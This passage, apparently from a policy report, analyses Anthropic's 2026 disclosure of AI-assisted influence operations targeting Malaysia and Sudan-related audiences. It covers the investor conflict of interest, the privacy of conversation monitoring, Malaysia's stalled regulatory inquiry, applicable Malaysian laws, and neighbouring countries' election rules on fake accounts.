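Anthropic also published the report while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June. Its shares began trading in November, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The report might have reassured investors with evidence of active monitoring, or worried them with accounts of governments misusing the product. Inventing a case would have been especially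 reckless then, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The timing is therefore weak evidence either for or against the findings.

### Abu Dhabi's investment

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns part of Anthropic. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind.

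Anthropic named MGX as a co-leader of its $30 billion funding round in February 2026. A few days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars. MGX also took part in the next round in May, when Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

The investment turned out to be very profitable. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported on MGX's success after the listing, and Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put the gain at $20 billion. Neither article gives the exact stake in its headline or summary, but a rough calculation is possible:

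$20 billion ÷ $965 billion ≈ 2%

MGX's true stake could be larger, because the gain doesn't include what MGX originally paid, or smaller, because Anthropic's stock market value may have been more than $965 billion. Either way, the stake is probably a few per cent at most.

A stake of that size gives MGX little formal control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. He noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it did not urgently need any one investor's money, but he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic has to raise more money later, it will have a reason to stay on good terms with large investors.

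The investment is not evidence that MGX or its chairman took part in the operation. Anthropic names no Emirati official or institution, and a government can own an investment company and run a covert campaign through different people. The investment also gives Anthropic no obvious motive to invent the accusation. The risk of upsetting a shareholder would be a reason to drop the case, so the decision to publish makes the basic finding somewhat more credible.

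It is harder to know whether the relationship affected what Anthropic left out. In the other three state-linked influence cases, Anthropic named institutions, such as Politology in the Central African Republic and three propaganda bodies in Iran, and published lists of outlets or other indicators. It did neither in the UAE case. Anthropic may have known less about the institution behind this operation. It may also have wanted to protect the Sudanese speakers and the organisations whose identities the operator copied, or to avoid a worse dispute with an investor. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which of these reasons applied.

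In the case study, Anthropic could at least have mentioned Abu Dhabi's stake in the company, but it did not. Biddle had made a similar complaint in June about a policy paper in which Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI. The paper did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company.

Corroboration from other companies would not completely remove this problem, because MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor. In 2025 xAI bought X, the company best placed to check the #SudanIslamists accounts. There is no sign that MGX has interfered with anyone's investigation, but a university or newspaper would be a more independent source.

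### Criticism of company threat reports

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage, and security researchers criticised it for a lack of evidence. Anthropic published no indicators that defenders could search for, and some critics dismissed the report as marketing. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs they could use to find such errors.

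Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more political objection, accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. This criticism doesn't fit the Kenyan and Malaysian cases very well. Anthropic stressed that the Kenyan posts reached nobody and that the Malaysian material never spread into authentic communities, which a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to do.

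Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about evidence, since it contains indicators for the Malaysian platform and for several hacking and surveillance cases. Anthropic says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse" and hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns. A report that outsiders can't fully verify may still help with this. X's staff, for example, can investigate an account on Anthropic's list without trusting the company's conclusion about BBS.

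Anthropic finds these operations by examining what its users type, which also creates a privacy problem. Few people will sympathise with someone who compiles dossiers on UN experts, but lawyers and journalists also give Claude confidential material, and an opposition party might use it to draft an election strategy. A false alarm could expose their work to the company's investigators.

Anthropic can reply that its rules prohibit these operations and that it can't enforce them without looking at users' conversations. Automated screening reduces the number of conversations people need to read. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that groups and summarises conversations so that analysts can see patterns without reading each one. But someone still has to read a user's material before accusing them of working for a government. Anthropic doesn't say in its chapter on influence operations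 how many innocent users' conversations its investigators read.

What happens to the information afterwards may matter more. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with "authorities and industry partners, where appropriate", but it doesn't name the authorities. Giving X a list of fake accounts is unlikely to put anyone in prison, but a government could jail an anonymous political writer if it were told who they are, especially in a country with broad laws against false information. Anthropic describes no such disclosure in the Kenyan case, and in the UAE case it mentions only industry partners. It could reassure users by publishing clear rules for when it contacts a government.

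Anthropic also has strong reasons to keep some evidence secret. Publishing the UAE-linked dossiers would spread personal information about the people the operator targeted, and naming the two Sudanese speakers could endanger them. But Anthropic could describe the general type of evidence behind each attribution without exposing any victims. For example, readers would learn much more from "we saw a payment from the company" than from "clear links".

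Social media companies have shared evidence more openly. From 2018, Twitter published large archives of posts from state-linked accounts it had removed, which outside researchers could analyze themselves. It disguised the names of smaller accounts. Conversations with Claude would be harder to release because they contain private plans and other people's personal details, and removing these might leave very little to study.

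A better option would be to let a few outside researchers inspect the records confidentially. They could report whether the evidence supports "high confidence" without publishing the doctrine file, and resolve the contradiction over whether anyone delivered the UN testimony. Anthropic should not choose the researchers alone, and they would need permission to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

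## What has Malaysia done since, and how prepared are Southeast Asian elections?

The Malaysian government has asked Anthropic to explain its findings, but on 23 November 2026 it told parliament that the inquiry had not advanced because the company had not replied. Malaysia must hold its next general election by February 2028. Its laws punish some of what the platform's operators allegedly did, but no Malaysian law seems to deal specifically with networks of fake accounts. Singapore and the Philippines have rules on such networks, while Indonesia and Thailand rely mostly on general rules.

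### From September to the November impasse

In its statement of 11 September, MCMC denied any involvement and said it was studying Anthropic's report and would seek information and explanations from the parties concerned, according to Haizan. The regulator would then decide on follow-up action within its powers, with other authorities if necessary. It did not name the parties. BBS and X would be obvious ones, but the official statements reported in November concern only Anthropic.

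Neow Choo Seong, youth information chief of the ethnic Chinese party MCA and communications director of its coalition, Barisan Nasional, wanted more than a review. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reported that on the same day he called the operation "a direct threat to Malaysia's electoral integrity". He called for MCMC, the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government technical agency, to investigate jointly and identify the network's backers. He also wanted new legislation against the misuse of generative AI, including for astroturfing, and a public account of the country's existing safeguards.

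Barisan Nasional joined Anwar Ibrahim's government after the 2022 election, although MCA received no ministers. Some of the earliest criticism therefore came from a coalition that had helped put Anwar in power.

Neow asked why a private company had found the operation before the authorities did. One reason is that no Malaysian agency could read the operators' conversations with Claude. But Malaysia Pulse and the fake accounts were public, so anyone monitoring political content on X could have noticed them.

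Azalina Othman Said, who has served as law minister under Anwar, urged a fair investigation on 12 September. According to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026), the questions to answer were who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served. These questions may have different answers, since someone with no ties to Anwar could have bought the artificial views that benefited him.

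The opposition pressed the matter in parliament from October, so politicians on both sides wanted to know who had paid, though probably for different reasons. The prime minister would face a scandal if evidence showed that the client was close to him, but evidence that a foreign salesman was only testing a dashboard would help to clear him.

In November the government gave much the same answer several times:

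- On 4 November, Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said MCMC was seeking further information and clarification from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026).
- On 17 November, the ministry told parliament in writing that MCMC was obtaining a fuller explanation and would then consider what to do, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story in Danish. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) reported that the possible steps included legal action.
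- On 23 November, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching told the lower house that MCMC had no new information because Anthropic had not responded. Morden reported that Wan Saiful Wan Jan, the opposition member who had raised the case in October, complained that she had given an identical answer on 11 November. "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments," Teo said.

Teo also said that members of parliament with evidence of AI manipulation involving the prime minister's accounts should give it to Parliament or MCMC, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026). The request is reasonable but probably won't help much, because an ordinary member of parliament cannot see X's login records or BBS's invoices and is less able than a regulator to obtain them.

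The government appears to have announced no progress between 23 November and 5 December. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the request, so only the ministry's account is known.

MCMC said on 11 September that it would seek information, but the statements reported in November do not include the date it first wrote to Anthropic. If it wrote in September, Anthropic had failed to answer a national regulator for about ten weeks. If it wrote only after Wan Saiful raised the case on 21 October, the delay was a month or less, which is easier to excuse. MCMC could settle the question by publishing its letter.

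### What could Anthropic hand over?

Anthropic may have legal reasons for caution. US law generally restricts companies that store people's communications from giving the contents to a foreign government outside formal legal channels, although it is unclear how far this applies to chatbot conversations. Malaysia and the United States have had a treaty for such requests since 2009. It covers criminal matters, so Malaysia would need a criminal investigation, and its attorney general's office would normally make the request. None of the official statements reported in November mentions using the treaty.

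Other questions would be easier to answer. Without handing over any conversations, Anthropic could tell MCMC when it banned the account and which fields the voter records contained. It could also explain what connected the platform to BBS. If Anthropic thinks it can't share this information, it could say so, and MCMC would then know it had to use the treaty.

MCMC can do more than send a letter, and it has taken stronger action against other technology companies. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. It restored access later that month, after X introduced new safeguards. The case shows that MCMC can get an AI company's attention when it treats a matter as urgent. But blocking Claude would be a poor way to get evidence, because it would hurt Malaysian users and might make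 Anthropic less willing to cooperate.

In May 2026 the regulator, MCMC, sent TikTok a legal notice over content about Malaysia's king. The notice required TikTok to explain its moderation failures and act immediately to correct them, according to Fortune's *Malaysia slams grossly offensive false menacing and insulting TikTok memes* (2026). There appears to be no public record of a similar notice to X about the thousand fake accounts, although Anthropic had published account names that MCMC could have cited.

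### Can MCMC investigate this case?

The operator had pursued a contract with MCMC, so a complete inquiry would have to examine the regulator's own dealings. The day after Anthropic published its report, MCMC issued a statement denying any involvement and saying it was still studying the report. The denial may well be true, but an inquiry that later reached the same conclusion would not reassure anyone who thought MCMC had made up its mind at the start.

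Another difficulty is that MCMC answers to the communications minister, Fahmi, who belongs to PKR, the party Anwar leads. Someone requested a million artificial views for Anwar's account. If the client turned out to be a PKR official or donor, MCMC would have to report a finding that embarrassed its own minister.

Teo was also the deputy minister who told parliament in November 2025 that claims of a fake network promoting Anwar were unsubstantiated, The Vibes reported. Those claims concerned other accounts, so Anthropic's report does not show that she was wrong. But a finding that someone had bought fake support for Anwar would make her earlier answer look complacent.

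The government has responded mainly through MCMC, the regulator, which said in a statement that the activities described were not part of its mandate and that it would work with other authorities where appropriate. There is a good case for giving MCMC at least some of the work. It already deals with social media companies, Anthropic found no evidence that it bought anything, and a regulator does nothing wrong merely by receiving a sales pitch.

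Public criticism has focused on the lack of results. Morden wrote that this lack raised questions about whether the authorities could investigate such operations and identify who was behind them. Neow's joint inquiry would reduce reliance on MCMC, but the police have a conflict of interest too, since Meta linked a network of fake accounts to the Royal Malaysia Police in 2022. CyberSecurity Malaysia has technical expertise but is also part of the government.

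Dividing the work would be more credible. MCMC could pursue X and the companies that hosted the platform, while a cross-party parliamentary committee examined MCMC's correspondence and questioned its staff about the contract. The committee could do this without records from Anthropic.

### Which Malaysian laws could apply?

Malaysia has several laws that might apply to parts of the operation. The table gives a rough assessment of how each could help against a seller in Istanbul and against an unidentified client in Malaysia.

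| Law | Relevant conduct | Foreign seller | Unknown Malaysian client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Sending false messages online to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone | Limited reach abroad | Possible, if the client ordered such a message |
| Online Safety Act 2025 | Failure by licensed platforms to deal with listed kinds of harmful content | No direct use | No direct use |
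| Election Offences Act 1954 | Promoting hostility between races or classes to influence votes | Difficult without Turkish help | Possible, with up to five years in prison |
| Personal Data Protection Act 2010 | Misusing personal data in commercial transactions | Weak if all processing took place abroad | Possible, if the client supplied the records unlawfully |

Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act makes it an offence to send certain false communications with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass. Since amendments in 2025, the maximum penalty has been two years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit. The dossiers fit this offence best, if someone sent them online. The artificial views fit it badly because a view is not a communication. A post praising the prime minister from an invented account misleads readers about its author, but a prosecutor would struggle to show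 that it was meant to harass anyone.

The Online Safety Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires licensed services to reduce harmful content such as child abuse material, scams and posts that promote hostility among the public. It does not list election manipulation by fake accounts as a separate category. The licensing scheme covers services with at least eight million users in Malaysia, and X told MCMC in early 2025 that it had fewer. If that is still true, the Act may not apply to the only platform the fake accounts used.

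The section on racial hostility in Malaysia's Election Offences Act covers acts "before, during or after an election", so it can apply to work the operators did long before polling day. The Kenyan rules mostly apply only once the election period begins. Anthropic reports that the operators in Malaysia used data to target divisions over race, religion and royalty. But a conviction would require an act or statement that tends to promote hostility. A list of divided constituencies would not be enough, and Anthropic quotes no message sent to voters.

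The same Act limits candidates' campaign spending, and in 2022 the limit for a parliamentary seat was 200,000 ringgit. A party official or businessman who paid a foreign contractor a year before the campaign would probably not have to report the payment as a candidate's expense. As of 2025 Malaysia had no general law on political donations, so investigators could not look for the payment in a public register. If a ministry or state company had paid, the anti-corruption commission could investigate the use of public money.

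Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to the federal and state governments. It covers commercial transactions, so whether it applies to political parties is arguable. A firm that sells voter profiles is engaged in commerce, but the Act generally does not apply to data processed wholly outside Malaysia. If someone broke into a Malaysian database to get the records, the Computer Crimes Act 1997 would be more useful, because it covers offences committed from abroad against computers in Malaysia.

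Any charge would depend on evidence, and Malaysia would need Turkey's help to question BBS's staff or seize its computers. BBS has promised to file a criminal complaint about possible misuse of its name. The complaint could help Malaysia if it led Turkish prosecutors to collect server and payment records.

Malaysia once had a law that addressed the problem much more directly. The Anti-Fake News Act, which parliament passed in April 2018, weeks before a general election, applied to false news published abroad if it concerned Malaysia or its citizens. It also made financing such news an offence, so it could have applied to a client who paid for false news but didn't write it. The maximum penalty was six years in prison, and critics feared that the government would use the law to silence them. The Pakatan Harapan coalition repealed it after coming to power.

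That history is a good reason to write any new law narrowly. A law on fake accounts could punish people who pay for or operate networks of invented voters without giving ministers the power to decide which political claims are true. It should exempt individuals who write under a pseudonym, since the harm in this case comes from making one customer's messages look like the views of many voters.

### The planned AI bill

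The government has cited its planned AI law as part of its response. In the written reply of 17 November, the communications ministry said Malaysia was still drafting the bill. EconoTimes reported that the bill's aims included accountability and risk management. Tjekdet reported that the ministry also promised to monitor AI misuse more closely and cooperate more with technology companies.

These aims are too general to show whether the bill would have helped here. It could address the immediate obstacle by requiring AI companies with many Malaysian users to name a local contact, preserve evidence of serious misuse and answer lawful requests by a deadline that MCMC could enforce. Such a duty would need limits, because a government could also use it to demand an opposition party's conversations with a chatbot.

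An AI law would have less effect on the seller, because BBS, or whoever ran the platform, could switch to a freely available model with no company behind it to receive a request. The law would do almost nothing to identify the client, because paying for fake support is the same act whether the contractor uses AI or people. Rules on campaign money and coordinated fake accounts would be better suited to identifying the client.

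### The 16th general election and the voter records

Malaysia's current parliament first met on 19 December 2022. The constitution gives it five years from that day, unless the king dissolves it earlier at the prime minister's request, and requires an election within 60 days of dissolution:

19 December 2027 + 60 days = 17 February 2028

Malaysians will vote in their 16th general election by 17 February 2028, and perhaps well before. Malaysia Pulse's domain dates from 10 May 2026, about 21 months before the last possible polling day. An operator has good reason to start that early, because new accounts need time to build a history. The government may have less time than that to pass new laws, since any bill still before parliament would lapse if parliament were dissolved early.

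The voter records are a more immediate concern, because the operators may still have them. Neither Anthropic nor MCMC has said publicly where the records came from.

Malaysia has had large data leaks and disputes over their source before. In May 2022, a seller on an online forum offered what he said were the details of 22.5 million Malaysians, taken from the national registration department. The home minister at the time denied that the data came from the department.

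The records themselves could help investigators trace their source. Polling-district codes would suggest a copy of the electoral roll, while telephone numbers or income bands would suggest that someone had merged the roll with a commercial or stolen database. The Election Commission updates the roll regularly, so the names would help to date the copy. If the records matched a particular edition, the commission could check which parties and candidates had received it. That would narrow the search for the client, but it wouldn't prove that any of them was the client, because copies circulate.

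Anthropic presumably saw some of this data when the operators had Claude build the targeting system. A description of the column headings might be the most useful thing Anthropic could send to Malaysia, and it wouldn't disclose anyone's personal details.

### Rules in neighbouring countries

Governments in the region have paid a lot of attention to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of a person. Anthropic describes the Malaysian operation as relying instead on ordinary text, artificial views and invented authors, so a ban on deepfakes would not protect a country from the same platform.

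| Country | Deepfakes of candidates | Networks of fake accounts | Next national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No specific election rule | No specific rule | By 17 February 2028 |
| Singapore | Ban during the election period | Government can order platforms to restrict accounts | By late 2030 |
| Philippines | Ban and AI disclosure in the 2025 election rules | Ban in the same rules | May 2028 |
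| Indonesia | Court limits on AI-altered campaign images | Limits on campaigns' official accounts only | 2029 |
| Thailand | General ban on deceptive campaigning | No specific rule | By early 2030 |

Singapore has the widest powers. A law passed in October 2024 bans realistic digital fakes of candidates from the day the government calls an election until polls close. In 2025 that period lasted 18 days. The ban would not have covered most of what the Malaysian operators did, and it would have started much too late.

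Two older Singaporean laws are more relevant. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as coordinated activity by two or more accounts to mislead users in Singapore. One person using several accounts does not count if none is fake or run by a bot. A thousand accounts in the names of invented voters would clearly meet the definition, and a minister could order the platform to restrict them. The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 covers covert online campaigns on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or company. It would be harder to use if a Singaporean politician had hired the foreign firm to run the campaign, because the firm would be acting for a local client.

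These powers work quickly because ministers can issue orders without first going to court. For the same reason, a government could use them against its critics, and the foreign interference law leaves little room for judges to review decisions made under it. Malaysia could adopt Singapore's definition with a different procedure, such as requiring a judge to approve any order during a campaign.

The Philippine election commission required candidates and parties in the May 2025 midterm elections to register their official online accounts and disclose their use of AI. It banned both deepfakes that spread disinformation and "false amplifiers", such as fake accounts, bots and astroturf groups. As written, the ban on false amplifiers covers the Malaysian case better than any deepfake law. But the commission has to prove who controls an account before it can punish a candidate, and the registration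 requirement does not reveal fake accounts.

Indonesia's election commission allowed each campaign up to 20 official accounts per platform for the 2024 election. The limit did not cover paid commentators, known in Indonesia as "buzzers", who posted from other accounts. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that candidates' campaign images must not be excessively altered with AI, but that ruling does not address networks of fake supporters.

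Thailand's election law bans deceiving voters or slandering candidates to win votes, and the election commission requires campaigns to report the online channels they use. These rules can apply to a false claim traceable to a campaign, but they are much less useful against an anonymous account that only expresses enthusiasm. Thailand had no separate law on AI in elections when it voted in February 2026.

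None of these systems deals well with a seller in one country, a client in another and accounts on an American platform. The most useful regional agreement might be a modest one to share account names, domains and server addresses among election authorities as soon as any of them receives them. A seller that failed to win customers in Malaysia could offer the same dashboards in Manila before the 2028 election there.

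### Earlier cases of paid manipulation

Politicians and governments in Southeast Asia were buying covert online support long before Claude existed. Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed people who did this work in the Philippines for a study published in 2018. They found that advertising and public relations strategists ran much of it alongside their work for ordinary brands. The Kenyan marketer's business looks very similar. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts that it linked to the man who had managed Rodrigo Duterte's social media campaign in 2016.

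An Indonesian case resembles the Malaysian one more closely. In October 2019 Facebook removed a network that posted about the independence movement in West Papua, and linked it to InsightID, a media company in Jakarta. The network had spent about $300,000 on advertising. Independent researchers had helped expose the company, but the public did not learn who its client was.

Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data, said on its website that it had supported Barisan Nasional in the state of Kedah in Malaysia's 2013 election with targeted messages about school improvements. That claim was advertising, like the platform's "military-grade" label, and in 2018 the prime minister's office denied having hired the firm.

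In a more recent case, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2026) reported in April that fake accounts and pro-Duterte influencers had amplified the Chinese Embassy's attacks on it to discredit its reporting on pro-Beijing influence operations. PCIJ had a stake in the finding because it was the target, but the attacks and the accounts were public, so others could check them. Amplification alone does not show that the embassy paid for it, because influencers may join an attack for their own reasons.

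### Researchers and election monitors

Research published before Anthropic's report suggests that Malaysia should look beyond fake accounts. Cyfluence Research Center's *Digital influence vectors in Malaysia* (2026) mapped Chinese accounts that reached Malaysian and other Southeast Asian audiences between August 2025 and February 2026. Eight connected state media outlets, including Xinhua, were at the centre, with a combined 79 million followers on X and Instagram. The accounts of officials and embassies formed a second tier.

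The follower count is more than twice Malaysia's population, so most of those followers must be abroad, fake or counted more than once. These outlets publish under their own names, unlike Malaysia Pulse, which hid where its state-media articles came from. A rule requiring platforms to label state media would therefore cover the accounts in the study but not a site like Malaysia Pulse.

After the disclosure, most of the prominent comment came from politicians and journalists. Koh described the case as part of continuing efforts to artificially manipulate Malaysia's information environment. As of early December, neither Bersih, Malaysia's coalition for clean elections, nor the Asian Network for Free Elections, which sends observers around the region, appears to have published a detailed assessment of the case.

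Election observers may not be set up for this kind of work. They usually arrive for the campaign and watch polling stations, counting and candidates' conduct, but an operator may build its network a year or more earlier. A small group of local researchers could start now by checking which of the accounts and domains Anthropic published are still active and looking for new accounts that behave the same way. They would need access to X's data, which has become expensive since X ended free access for researchers in 2023.
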